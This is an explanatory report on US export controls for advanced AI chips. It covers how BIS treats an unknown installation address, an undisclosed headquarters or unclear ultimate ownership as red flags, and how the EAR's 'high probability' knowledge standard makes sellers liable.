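# Unknown end users, undisclosed headquarters and incomplete ownership as warning signs in US exports of AI chips

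## What the chip rules control and which facts about a buyer matter

US export controls restrict who abroad may receive the most powerful AI chips built with American technology. A seller needs a government licence to send these chips, or servers that contain them, to certain countries. It also needs one to send them anywhere outside the United States for a company if that company or its ultimate parent (the company at the top of its chain of ownership) is headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. A seller therefore cannot tell from the delivery address alone whether a sale needs a licence. If the seller cannot find out where the chips will run, who will run them or who owns the buyer, the US government treats the gap as a "red flag", meaning a circumstance that should make the seller suspect a violation and that obliges it to inquire before shipping.

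### The agency, its regulations and the goods they cover

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces export controls on civilian goods and on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Its rules are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), parts 730 to 774 of title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations. BIS gets its authority from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. As BIS explains in *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026), the act lets it regulate the movement of goods under US jurisdiction, even between foreign countries, and keep a list of foreign parties that it regards as threats. The most important list for chips is the Entity List. Exports to anyone on it need a licence, which BIS usually refuses.

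Each item on the control list has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), which shows what controls apply. The first digit gives the broad category: 3 for electronics, 4 for computers, 5 for telecommunications and information security. Advanced AI chips come under ECCN 3A090, and computers that contain them come under 4A090. Whether 3A090 covers a chip depends largely on its total processing performance (TPP), which is how many trillion operations it can perform per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion eight-bit operations a second has a TPP of 8,000. Paragraph .a of the entry covers the more powerful chips, and paragraph .b covers a less powerful band below them.

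Servers are harder to classify because they usually have encryption functions and may already have an ECCN for that reason, such as 5A992. BIS addressed this in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) by adding paragraphs marked ".z" to nine existing ECCNs. A 5A992.z server is an encryption-capable server that also contains a controlled chip, so the chip controls apply to the whole server. Exporters were still unsure about this in 2026, when one asked whether a piece of BIS guidance applied only to ".a" items under 3A090 and 4A090. BIS replied in *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) that it also applied to the related ".z" goods. BIS calls all of these "advanced computing items".

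BIS gave its reasons for the controls in the rule that introduced them, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). It wrote that China had mobilised vast resources for defence modernisation, partly through "military-civil fusion", a strategy of using civilian industry and research for military ends. In its *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), BIS wrote that China uses the chips to speed up military planning and logistics, run autonomous systems for electronic warfare and signals intelligence, and improve calculations in the design of nuclear and hypersonic weapons. ("Diversion" means moving a controlled item to an unauthorised user, use or place.)

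BIS names no particular unit or weapons programme in the guidance, so outsiders have to take much of its account on trust. It is harder to dispute that a chip that can train a model to recommend shoes can also run a weapons simulation. Nothing in the hardware distinguishes a permitted buyer from a forbidden one, so the rules rely heavily on facts about the people and places involved.

In *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), BIS follows an executive order and writes "super intelligence", or SI, where it used to write "artificial intelligence". The "SI semiconductors" in documents from late 2026 are therefore the same products that earlier rules called AI chips.

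### One server order and the parties to it

Suppose a maker in California sells 200 servers to a reseller in Rotterdam, which has found a customer with a data centre near Madrid.

When the servers leave California, the maker has made an export, which BIS defines as "an actual shipment or transmission out of the United States". If the reseller unloads them into its own warehouse and sends them to Spain months later, the second shipment is a reexport, which BIS describes in *Reexport* (section 734.14 of the EAR) as a shipment from one foreign country to another. If the crates only pass through Rotterdam on the way to Spain, however, the maker has exported them to Spain, under a provision that the regulations website CustomsMobile reproduces.

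If the Madrid company then sells half the servers to another Spanish firm, the sale is an in-country transfer, even though the servers cross no border. The University of Washington's glossary entry *Transfer* describes this as a shipment or release from one person to another within a single foreign country. BIS's 2025 guidance uses a wider definition, "a change in end use or end user", so a transfer can take place without the servers moving. Exports, reexports and in-country transfers can all need a licence, so the duty to get one can fall on companies further down the supply chain as well as the American maker.

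In a January 2009 advisory opinion, BIS held that a data centre renting out computing power over a network was not exporting anything to its customers, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The November 2026 rule narrowed that position for large volumes of computing power.

Section 748.5 of the EAR defines the roles of the companies in the order. The Rotterdam reseller is the purchaser, which BIS defines as the person abroad who enters into the transaction to buy an item for delivery to the ultimate consignee. The trucking firm that takes the crates to Madrid as an agent is an intermediate consignee. The data centre's operator is the ultimate consignee, the principal party abroad that receives the goods, and is also the end user if it runs the servers itself.

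The data centre that receives the chips is often not the end user, because many data centres house machines that other companies operate. If the Madrid site takes delivery for an AI developer that will run the servers, the developer is the end user. For such arrangements, BIS guidance advises sellers to obtain a written statement from the data centre that the end user has authority to operate there. Under the definitions in section 748.5, a forwarding agent can be neither the ultimate consignee nor the end user, so an order form that names a freight company as either one omits the real recipient.

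The maker in California may never speak to anyone in Madrid, in which case it relies heavily on what the reseller is willing to tell it. The Census Bureau's *Who Is the Ultimate Consignee?* (2023), which deals with exports in general, describes a foreign buyer that resells goods and refuses "for competitive reasons" to name its customers, even when the US seller asks. Asking shows due diligence but doesn't guarantee an answer. The reseller's motive can be honest, since a maker that knew the customer's name could sell to it directly. But a reseller supplying a forbidden customer would also refuse, and would give the same reason.

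### Country Group D:5, and why Macau has its own mention

BIS sorts countries into lettered groups. According to the law firm Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash* (2025), countries in D:1 and D:4 face stricter controls because of concerns about national security or missile technology, and those in D:5 are under a US arms embargo. China is in D:5. For export-control purposes, "China" includes Hong Kong, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

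Macau, like Hong Kong, is a Special Administrative Region of China. According to answers that BIS gave exporters, the October 2022 controls applied to Hong Kong from the outset but to Macau only from 17 January 2023. Thompson Hine's *BIS Includes Macau Under Semiconductor Export Controls Implemented Against China* (2023) explains that China grants Macau limited autonomy in economic and commercial relations, but BIS saw a risk that chips sent there would go on to the rest of China. BIS repeated this explanation in *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). The chip rules often use the phrase "Country Group D:5 or Macau" because Macau is not in that country group.

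### Where the chips go, who uses them and who owns the user

To tell whether the Madrid order needs a licence, the seller has to know where the servers will be, who will use them, and where the buyer and its ultimate parent are headquartered.

Location matters because exports to some countries require a licence almost regardless of who is buying. These are the countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, apart from a few that BIS also places in its more favoured groups A:5 and A:6. Since November 2026 they also include Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exclusion for companies with their headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States. Spain is not among them, but the seller can rely on that only if the servers are going to Spain. To establish this, the seller needs the address of the building that will house the servers, not the address of the reseller's warehouse.

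An export may require a licence because of who the user is, even where the country does not trigger the requirement. The user may be on the Entity List, or the seller may know that the user will use the chips for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. Separate "catch-all" controls in part 744 of the EAR can apply to those uses.

A seller can't tell where a buyer is headquartered or who owns it just by visiting its premises. The Madrid company may have a Spanish name, Spanish staff and a real building full of machines, and still belong to a group run from Shenzhen. In section 744.23 as it stood in January 2025, BIS gives the example of a cloud provider that is headquartered in China but operates elsewhere. The seller also has to look past the first owner it finds. If a Luxembourg holding company owns the Madrid company, the seller still has to learn who owns the holding company,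 and so on to the top.

BIS suggests in its 2025 guidance that sellers record the headquarters of the customer or its ultimate parent, and do the same for the end user if that is a different company. For a sale through a reseller, this can mean identifying four headquarters: those of the reseller, the reseller's parent, the end user and the end user's parent.

None of this information can substitute for the rest. An inspector who visits the site can confirm that 200 servers are running near Madrid without learning anything about the shareholders. A company register extract that raises no concerns doesn't show whether the servers reached Spain.

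### A known headquarters and an unknown one

If the seller learns that the Madrid company's ultimate parent has its headquarters in Shenzhen, the seller needs a licence unless one of the EAR's exceptions applies. BIS confirmed in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that this holds even when the buyer itself is outside D:5 and Macau. The requirement does not depend on suspicion, so it applies even if the company volunteered the name of its parent and has harmless plans for the servers.

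If the seller cannot find out where the parent is, that is a red flag, but it does not prove that the owner is Chinese or by itself create a licence requirement. Under BIS's 2025 guidance, a red flag exists if the seller does not know the installation address, cannot determine whether the headquarters is in a D:5 country or Macau, or has a customer who "refuses to disclose or provides incomplete information" about the headquarters.

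The seller then has to make inquiries. If reliable documents show that the buyer's parent company is in Dublin, its headquarters is no longer a reason to require a licence. If they show a parent in Shenzhen, the seller must apply for one. If the customer never answers, the seller cannot treat the silence as clearance, because "knowledge" under the EAR includes awareness of a high probability that a fact is true, and BIS forbids sellers to "self-blind" by avoiding information that would reveal a problem.

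A seller that treats every gap in a buyer's ownership or headquarters information as proof of Chinese ownership will turn away lawful customers, some of whom withhold details for ordinary commercial reasons. But if it takes a gap as permission to sell, it may ship without a required licence, because the requirement depends on where the buyer's parent is actually headquartered, even if that is undisclosed.

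### The main rules, October 2022 to November 2026

- October 2022: BIS imposed the first controls on advanced AI chips, and computers containing them, for China.
- January 2023: BIS extended those controls to Macau.
- November 2023: the licence requirement based on a company's headquarters took effect.
- December 2024: BIS added eight red flags to help exporters spot risky transactions, as the law firm Squire Patton Boggs reports in *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*.
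- 15 January 2025: BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule, with a worldwide licence requirement for the most advanced chips.
- 16 January 2025: BIS tightened due diligence in the chip supply chain with *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025).
- May 2025: BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, and issued its guidance on diversion.
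- September 2025: BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended Entity List restrictions to companies that listed parties own by half or more, and which, as Thompson Hine's *White House Announces One Year Suspension of the BIS Affiliates Rule* (2025) explains, the government soon agreed to suspend (the suspension now runs through 10 January 2027).
- January 2026: BIS replaced its presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain chips going to China and Macau, in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).
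- May 2026: BIS confirmed that it was still enforcing the headquarters requirement.
- November 2026: BIS brought large-scale remote access under control, added the five countries with a high risk of diversion, and formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule.

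## How not knowing can count as knowledge

The maker in California has asked who owns the Madrid company, and the reseller in Rotterdam has not answered. The maker can get into trouble even over a fact it never learned. The government can treat someone who avoids learning a fact as having known it, and for some violations it doesn't have to show knowledge at all.

### The definition

BIS defines knowledge in section 772.1 of the EAR to include both "positive knowledge that the circumstance exists or is substantially certain to occur" and "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence". Evidence of "the conscious disregard of facts known to a person", or that the person wilfully avoided facts, supports an inference of that awareness. The definition also covers variants such as "reason to know" and "reason to believe".

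Suppose the maker's engineers keep getting installation questions about the Madrid order from a Shenzhen company's email address. If the sales manager reads the emails, files them and ships the order, that is conscious disregard. If the manager guesses what the emails mean and tells the engineers to stop asking who is writing, that is wilful avoidance. In both cases, BIS could argue that the maker knew the Madrid company has a Chinese parent, even though nobody had told it.

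Missing information does not by itself mean that a seller has disregarded or avoided the facts. The seller may simply never have heard who owns its customer. Red flags in a deal matter legally because they give the seller a reason to ask, and a failure to ask then begins to look like avoidance.

The "high probability" wording has been in the EAR since 1996, according to the New York University blog Compliance & Enforcement, and in the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act since 1988, where it applies to companies that pay bribes through agents. In both cases, a company that deals through an agent or a reseller can arrange not to learn what happens next.

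BIS attaches no percentage to "high probability", and its definition of knowledge doesn't specify when a company, as opposed to a person, knows something. Export Law Blog raised this second problem about BIS's charges against Amplifier Research, noting that neither the definition nor section 764.2, which lists the violations, settles whether BIS can attribute every employee's knowledge to the employer. The law firm blog GW Thompson Law discusses a case that depended on a tip-off from an outsider, in which BIS's charging letter left unclear whether the recipient had ever read the tip-off. If the recipient never opened the message, it is hard to see what the company consciously disregarded.

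### Six steps for a seller

BIS sets out how it expects sellers to behave under this standard in its six-step "Know Your Customer" guidance (*Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*).

1. Look for red flags. The seller considers anything abnormal that suggests the goods are going to the wrong user, use or place. BIS's examples include a small bakery that orders several sophisticated lasers, and 120-volt equipment bound for a country that runs on 220. The list is only illustrative, so a seller can't clear an order just because nothing on the list matches it.
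2. Inquire. If information that reaches the firm raises a red flag, the firm has "a duty to check out the suspicious circumstances" and to ask about the end use, the end user and the final destination.
3. Do not self-blind. The firm must not cut off information that would reach it in the normal course of business, for example by having its sales staff tell customers not to discuss the real end user. Such a policy gives no protection from liability, and usually counts against the firm in an enforcement case.
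4. Train staff. What one employee knows can count as what the firm knows, so the firm needs procedures that bring worrying information to a senior person who can judge it. Failing to set them up can itself be a form of self-blinding.
5. Reevaluate. The seller goes back over everything it has learned. If the answers explain or justify the red flag, the sale can go ahead. If they don't and the seller ships anyway, it runs the risk of having had "knowledge".
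6. Refrain, or ask BIS. A seller that still has concerns should either drop the sale or send BIS all the relevant information, normally as a licence application, and wait.

The fifth step is easy to skip, because a busy compliance officer might close the file once the maker has made an inquiry and received a reply. Suppose the Rotterdam reseller finally writes back that the Madrid company belongs to "a European investment group" but doesn't name the group. The maker still can't tell where the ultimate parent is, so the red flag remains, and the maker has to press for a better answer or go to the sixth step.

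### When a seller may take the customer's word

Under the same guidance, if there are no red flags and no express requirement in the EAR, an exporter has "no affirmative duty" to inquire, verify or "go behind" what the customer says. It can rely on the customer's statements and repeat them in the documents it files.

For most goods, this means a seller can do business with a customer whose owners it has never heard of. BIS ties the duty to inquire to red flags "in the information that comes to your firm", so a seller that has received no odd information does not have to inquire.

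For sellers of AI chips, a customer's missing address or headquarters is itself a red flag. A seller without that information can't say that it saw no red flags and took the customer's word. It has to get the information before it can benefit from the rule.

For every exporter, the rule determines only whether the seller had to investigate, so it doesn't make an unlicensed shipment lawful if the customer was lying.

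### Violations with and without knowledge

BIS's *Part 764* lists the violations and sanctions, which differ in what the government has to show about the accused person's state of mind.

| Provision | State of mind | How it could arise in the Madrid order |
|---|---|---|
| § 764.2(a), prohibited conduct | None stated | The maker ships without a required licence because forged papers hid a parent in Shenzhen |
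| § 764.2(e), acting with knowledge of a violation | Knowledge, including awareness of a high probability | A Dutch warehouse goes on storing the servers after learning that they left California unlawfully |
| § 764.2(h), evasion | Intent to evade the rules | The reseller sets up a Spanish shell company to hide the real buyer |
| § 764.3(b), criminal liability | Wilfulness | A sales manager helps to forge the ownership papers |

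The licence requirement based on a chip buyer's headquarters belongs in the top row, because it depends on where the parent actually is. A seller that asked every sensible question and was deceived by a good forgery can still face a civil penalty. BIS may be lenient with such a seller, but section 764.2(a) does not make diligence a defence.

Some licence requirements arise only if the seller has knowledge, including several of the catch-all controls on weapons of mass destruction. General Prohibition Ten, the last in BIS's *General prohibitions and determination of applicability*, also depends on knowledge. It forbids anyone to sell, buy, finance, store, use, transport or service an item while knowing that someone has violated the EAR in connection with it, or is about to, and no licence exception applies. Section 764.2(e) lists the same conduct as a violation and adds negotiations to facilitate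 it.

General Prohibition Ten therefore applies to people who never exported anything, such as the bank that lends the reseller the purchase price and the trucking firm that takes the crates to Madrid. It continues to apply after delivery. If the maker later learns that the Madrid company's parent is in Shenzhen, the sale was already a violation, and sending an engineer to repair a failed server would be another. One of BIS's red flags covers requests to service or upgrade an item when a required licence was probably never obtained.

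Under the U.S. Code, the civil fine for each violation can reach $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Inflation adjustments have raised the fixed amount to $374,474 (eCFR, *Adjustments for inflation to civil monetary penalties*). This 2025 amount still applied in 2026 because a government shutdown had stopped officials from producing the price data for October 2025, and the White House budget director, Vought (2026), told agencies in *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026* to keep their penalties unchanged.

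The fixed amount hardly matters for AI servers. If the 200 servers cost $300,000 each, the order is worth $60 million and the maximum fine for one violation is $120 million. BIS can also deny a company its export privileges, which could be worse than the fine for a firm that sells mostly abroad. A wilful violation is a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison.

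### The 2004 attempt to change the definition

In October 2004, BIS tried to make the definition of knowledge more definite. Its proposed rule, *Revised "Knowledge" Definition, Revision of "Red Flags" Guidance and Safe Harbor*, would have replaced "high probability" with "more likely than not", so that a seller would have knowledge of a fact if a reasonable person in its situation would conclude that the fact was more likely than not. The rule would also have removed the words "known to a person" from the phrase about disregarded facts and made clear that other kinds of evidence could show knowledge.

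BIS called the new wording a clarification. It argued that companies already treated anything more likely than not as highly probable, and that a company with real grounds for concern would apply for a licence or give up the sale under either wording.

This doesn't fit ordinary English, in which a 51 per cent chance is "more likely than not" but few people would call it a high probability. The SBA Office of Advocacy, which represents small firms within the US government, also objected. It argued in *Advocacy Urges Commerce to Analyze Impacts on Small Exporters* (2004) that the change made knowledge easier to prove, so small businesses could become liable for conduct that had previously been safe. The reasonable-person test could also have caught a seller that honestly missed what most people in its position would have noticed.

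In return, BIS offered sellers a safe harbour from liability. To use it, a seller had to meet the licence requirements for the item and destination, check the parties against the government's lists, resolve any red flags and, before shipping, report to BIS what it had found and how it had resolved the red flags. BIS expected to answer most reports within 45 days. It would not bring a case over the red flags if it agreed that the seller had resolved them, or told the seller that it would not be responding. This protection applied only if the seller had left out nothing material and did not actually know or believe that the worrying fact was more likely than not to be true. The seller could not apply for a licence for the same deal while BIS was considering the report.

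The proposal had other features that would help a chip seller today. BIS would have expected a manufacturer that had negotiated a sale of specially ordered equipment to inquire more deeply than a distributor of off-the-shelf goods. The proposal also gave an example of a properly resolved red flag, in which a customer suddenly changes the delivery address and the seller establishes that a fire recently damaged the original site. The current guidance doesn't adjust the depth of inquiry to the seller, and none of its general steps comes with an example of a sufficient answer.

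Exporters disliked the proposal. BIS received 18 comments, nine of them from associations, and the most common complaint was that the new definition changed the substance of the rule. Many commenters found the safe harbour long and complicated. Several predicted that hardly anyone would use it, and some thought a licence application would be simpler and probably quicker. BIS withdrew the whole proposal in October 2006, explaining in the Federal Register (2006) that it would not make exporters' responsibilities clearer or the regulations more effective.

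The list of red flags grew anyway, from 12 entries in 2004, past the 23 BIS had proposed, to 29 by the end of September 2025. Sellers never got the safe harbour, so a chip maker that has investigated a buyer and is fairly satisfied still has no comparable way to get BIS's agreement before it ships, short of applying for a licence.

### How BIS uses "high probability" now

BIS kept the old wording and has recently begun to rely on it. On 13 May 2025 it published guidance on how General Prohibition Ten applies to certain advanced chips made in China. According to the law firm Hughes Hubbard (2025), BIS considered these chips likely to depend on US technology or software, so there was "a high probability that a BIS license was required" to design and produce them. BIS warned that anyone in the world who used such a chip without authorisation could face penalties, including imprisonment.

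This was a new use of the definition. Normally BIS has to collect evidence that a particular company was aware of a high probability. Here it announced the probability to everyone, so a data centre operator that has read the announcement will struggle to argue that it suspected nothing. The guidance concerned Chinese chips, whereas the usual worry is American chips going to China, but BIS could use the same method for a particular trade route or type of buyer.

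On the same day, BIS issued a policy statement about companies that train AI models for customers headquartered in China or other arms-embargoed countries. Supplying chips for that work can require a licence if the supplier knows that the model will be used for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. Knowledge again includes awareness of a high probability of such use. Hughes Hubbard expected BIS to base enforcement cases on these documents.

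Eleven weeks later, Cadence Design Systems pleaded guilty and settled with BIS in a $140 million resolution. The case concerned its chip-design tools, not AI chips. After China's National University of Defense Technology was added to the Entity List in February 2015, Cadence kept doing business with a customer called Central South CAD Center. BIS concluded that Cadence had reason to know the customer was the university under another name.

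*From Peanuts to Elephant-Sized Penalties* (Carlson, 2025) lists the evidence, which was scattered around the company. The customer's address closely matched one on the university's campus. Employees in China sometimes wrote the customer's initials next to the university's name in Chinese characters, and sent documents to its staff at university email addresses. Technicians installed hardware at university sites. Finance staff could find no internet presence or credit history for the customer.

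The finance staff's discovery is the most relevant to hidden owners because it concerned missing information. They could not verify anything about the customer, which BIS said "should have prompted further due diligence". But Cadence also had the campus address and the email accounts, which pointed to a particular identity for the customer. A seller that knows only that its buyer's owner is undisclosed has much less evidence, and BIS would find it harder to show that the seller was aware of a high probability of Chinese ownership.

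The words "should have prompted" are also close to the reasonable-person test that BIS gave up in 2006. They concern what Cadence ought to have done with its information, while the definition refers to conscious disregard and wilful avoidance. Cadence settled, so no judge had to decide whether the definition also covers a failure to act on such information.

In January 2019, Cadence asked the customer for a letter confirming that no prohibited user or use was involved, but the request did not protect Cadence. Its export compliance team consisted of one person, whom nobody accused of knowing the facts, but BIS combined what the sales, technical, finance, legal, engineering and materials staff each knew. Carlson calls this the "collective knowledge doctrine", under which the government can infer a company's knowledge, but not its intent, from what its employees collectively know. For a chip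 maker, an odd email to an engineer and a failed credit check in finance can together count as knowledge even if the two employees never speak.

### Whether the guidance is binding

BIS writes that its "Know Your Customer" guidance "does not change or interpret the EAR", but an exporter could fairly object that it works like a binding rule. The guidance refers to a "duty" to check out red flags. Red Flag 21 requires the seller to resolve uncertainty about owners and users before it proceeds. Under Red Flag 27, BIS treats two connected chip factory buildings as a single facility unless it has issued an advisory opinion that resolves the matter. Red Flag 29, which BIS has suspended, contains an "affirmative duty" to work out ownership shares. *Know your customer guidance*, on the BIS website, goes further and describes a duty to "exercise due diligence" and to "ensure" an appropriate end user.

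BIS's own history gives the objection some support. In 2004, BIS wanted to give the red flags a formal role in the safe harbour, and it proposed deleting the sentence stating that the guidance does not change or interpret the EAR. BIS withdrew the proposal, leaving the sentence in place, and then added new red flags worded as obligations. BIS's statement that a firm can be liable for what an employee knows also appears in this guidance and not in the definition, an omission that Export Law Blog complained about.

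BIS has a good answer to most of this. A seller that sees a warning and looks away has wilfully avoided facts under section 772.1, and this would be true even if BIS had never published a list. The list lets sellers learn what BIS will find suspicious before they receive a charging letter. BIS also has to base any charge on a violation in section 764.2. If the maker ignores every red flag in the Madrid order and the parent turns out to be headquartered in Dublin, the maker has been reckless, but it has not broken a licence requirement based on the parent's headquarters.

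The answer is weaker for Red Flags 27 and 29. Treating two buildings as one, or telling a seller to get a licence if it can't work out a shareholding, goes beyond describing how BIS infers what someone knew. BIS could also point out that its disclaimer is in paragraph (a) of the supplement, with the six steps, while the red flags are in paragraph (b). A seller could contest all this before a judge, but few will want to when a single server order can bring a fine of $120 million.

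## The red flags for an unknown address, headquarters or owner

BIS has published two warnings that apply directly when a seller cannot find out a chip buyer's address, headquarters or owner. In December 2024 it added Red Flag 21 to the list in its "Know Your Customer" guidance. On 13 May 2025 it published separate guidance on the diversion of AI chips. This guidance has eleven red flags, the fifth of which covers missing addresses and headquarters. BIS numbers the lists separately, so flag 5 of the May 2025 guidance is not Red Flag 5 on the older list, which concerns customers who offer cash for very expensive goods.

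### Red Flag 21

In Red Flag 21, BIS describes an order "for which the ultimate owner or user of the items is uncertain". Its example is a request to ship chipmaking equipment to a distributor that has no factory. Suppliers usually customise such equipment for the factory that will use it, or install it there. The distributor cannot be the user, so the supplier doesn't know who is. BIS writes that this uncertainty "needs to be resolved" before the seller proceeds, particularly for goods whose owner and user a seller would typically know, such as advanced computing items, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment.

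Older entries on the list cover parts of the problem, such as a customer who is reluctant to explain the end use, vague delivery dates, a freight forwarder as the final destination, and a buyer who is evasive about whether the goods are for domestic use or export. None of them mentions an unknown owner.

The factory example fits AI servers less well than it fits chipmaking machines. An eight-chip server is a standard product that distributors buy and sell, and its maker may never send an engineer to the site. A distributor selling four servers could reasonably argue that it would not "typically" know the final user. The argument is weaker for a maker filling a large order, because someone has to plan the power, cooling and networking before hundreds of servers arrive. Either seller would have to argue that BIS is wrong about the trade, since BIS names advanced computing items in the text.

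Red Flag 21 concerns the owner of the goods, who may not be the owner of the buyer. If the Madrid company confirms that it has bought the 200 servers and will run them itself, the maker knows who owns and will use them. On a narrow reading, this resolves Red Flag 21 even if the maker never learns who owns the Madrid company. BIS also uses the phrase "ultimate owner or beneficiary", which might cover the buyer's own owners, but its example identifies only the company that will use the machine.

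BIS added Red Flag 21 and seven others in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). Sellers had to take account of them from 2 December 2024, the day the rule took effect. According to the law firm Covington, sellers had until 31 December to comply with most of the rule's other provisions. The earlier date for the red flags makes sense if a red flag only describes something that a careful seller would have noticed anyway.

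In the same rule, BIS created a licence exception for some high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip. It excluded sales to distributors because it saw a greater risk of diversion in those sales. The exception also has its own red flag, which is a difference of more than 1 per cent between the number of memory units sent for packaging and the number in the finished chips. The exporter must resolve the discrepancy before it ships anything more. If it can't, it must report to BIS within 60 days of finding the discrepancy.

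For Red Flag 21, BIS doesn't specify how certain a seller has to be about the user, and there is no short report a seller can file if it remains uncertain.

### Flag 5, phrase by phrase

Flag 5 in BIS's May 2025 guidance begins, "The ultimate delivery or installation address is unknown." Because of the word "ultimate", the address of the first warehouse the goods reach isn't enough. It is less clear whether a seller can avoid the flag by knowing the delivery address but not the installation address. The safer reading is that the seller needs both, because BIS later suggests collecting the addresses where the goods will be "delivered and installed". An address can also be "unknown" because the seller never asked for it, which leaves the seller in the same position as if it had asked and got no answer.

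The second sentence begins with a seller who is "unable to determine" whether the customer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau. This is a yes-or-no question, so the seller could in principle answer it without learning the exact location. For example, a family-owned group that wants to keep its shareholders private might have an auditor confirm that none of its parent companies is headquartered in those places.

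This part of flag 5 applies only to the customer and its parent, and in a sale through a reseller the customer is the reseller. If the Rotterdam reseller is a well-known Dutch company with a Dutch parent, the maker can confirm its headquarters in minutes and still not know who will use the chips in Madrid. Red Flag 21 covers that unknown user, while flag 5 covers the unknown parent of an otherwise known buyer. A seller that follows only one of them can miss a Chinese user or a Chinese parent, depending on which flag it skips.

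Another red flag is a customer that refuses to disclose the location of its headquarters or ultimate parent, or gives "incomplete information" about it. Incomplete information is probably more common than refusal, since a buyer with something to hide can name a holding company without disclosing who owns it.

### Whether one gap is enough

BIS lists these gaps in one numbered entry, but the wording doesn't require all of them to be present. BIS uses "or" within the second sentence and never joins it to the first with "and". A single gap can also conceal a licence requirement, because chips bound for Shenzhen need a licence even if the buyer is Norwegian, and chips bound for Oslo need one if the buyer's ultimate parent has its headquarters in Shenzhen.

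Wiley Rein's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance* (2025) and Arnold & Porter's *Rescind and Replace* (2025) list an unknown address and an undetermined headquarters as separate red flags. Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* (2025) gives a missing address as an example on its own. These law firms' advice to clients doesn't bind BIS, but a seller that waited until a second piece of information was missing before asking questions would be going against all three.

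Arnold & Porter's version of the headquarters flag is narrower than BIS's original. It describes a customer who is "coy" about its headquarters or parent, which leaves out customers who are frank but don't know. For example, a subsidiary's manager may not know who is behind the fund that bought its parent last year. Under BIS's wording, the seller still has a red flag because it cannot determine where the ultimate parent is.

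The right response also depends on whether the seller lacks evidence or the customer has refused to answer. If the seller only lacks evidence, the customer can help, but so can any other reliable source, such as a company register or a stock exchange filing. If the customer has refused to answer, a public filing can still establish where the parent is, but the seller may wonder why the customer wouldn't name a parent that anyone could look up.

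A customer that declines to name its parent after hearing that a Chinese parent would mean the sale needs a licence also gives the seller reason to suspect that the parent is Chinese. The refusal would help BIS show that the seller was aware of a high probability of Chinese ownership. It is far from proof of that ownership, since the customer may have promised its investors confidentiality.

BIS doesn't treat all refusals the same way. Flags 10 and 11 apply whenever a customer "does not or cannot" give an assurance, whatever the reason. At the end of the guidance, BIS writes only that a customer's unwillingness to attest to requested information "may be a red flag". A customer that refuses to give its headquarters therefore always raises a flag, but refusing to sign another part of the seller's form may not.

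### The other ten flags

| Flag | Circumstance | What may be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The customer received no advanced computing items before October 2022 | The company may exist to get round the controls |
| 2 | The customer's imports of these items have risen significantly since then | It may be buying for someone else |
| 3 | The customer gives a home address and no other place of use, for more chips than personal use would explain | The real site is missing |
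| 4 | The company has little or no online presence, or its English and non-English websites differ in a worrying way | The company may be a shell, or may describe its owners differently to different readers |
| 6 | The consignee is a bank, mail centre, freight forwarder or similar business with no need for many chips | Someone else will receive the goods |
| 7 | The customer shares an address, or nearly does, with a party on the US government's screening lists | The customer may be a front for that party |
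| 8 | The reported end user's premises are a law office, virtual office or shipping company | The end user may not operate there |
| 9 | The purchaser's address is in a D:1, D:4 or D:5 country that requires a licence | The goods may end up with the purchaser |
| 10 | The data centre does not or cannot confirm that it has enough power, cooling and space | The chips may be going elsewhere |
| 11 | An IaaS provider (a company that rents out computing power) does not or cannot confirm that its users are not headquartered in China | Chinese companies may use the chips remotely |

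Once a buyer answers flag 5 by supplying an address, the seller can use flags 3, 6 and 8 to judge whether anyone could plausibly run servers there. Flag 7 might have exposed Cadence's customer, whose address closely matched one on the campus of a university on the Entity List. The website comparison in flag 4 takes little effort and can reveal, for instance, that a company calls itself a Singapore start-up in English and the overseas arm of a Shenzhen group in Chinese. Flag 9 would cover a purchaser with a Hong Kong address who orders servers for delivery in Spain. Spain as a destination does not require a licence, but the seller has reason to ask why the order came from Hong Kong.

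Flag 11 is oddly narrow. BIS limits it to users headquartered in China, leaving out Macau, other D:5 countries and ultimate parents, so a provider could truthfully give the assurance while renting to a Singapore subsidiary of a Shenzhen company. The flag also covered business that was generally lawful at the time, since BIS did not treat renting out computing power as an export. In May 2025 a Chinese user was a concern mainly because the provider might be helping to train a model for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. Since November 2026, supplying chips to a data centre that will provide such users with large volumes of computing power has needed a licence in its own right.

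### Ordinary start-ups

The AI industry reasonably complains that this list also describes ordinary start-ups. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, weeks after the first chip controls, so legitimate demand for AI chips rose sharply at almost the same time as the motive for smuggling them. Flags 1 and 2 together apply to every customer that has started buying the chips since October 2022 and every older customer whose purchases have grown significantly. A cloud company founded in 2024 has flag 1 from the start. If it has a one-page website and rents a virtual office, it may also have flags 4 and 8, and on paper it looks much like a smuggler's shell company.

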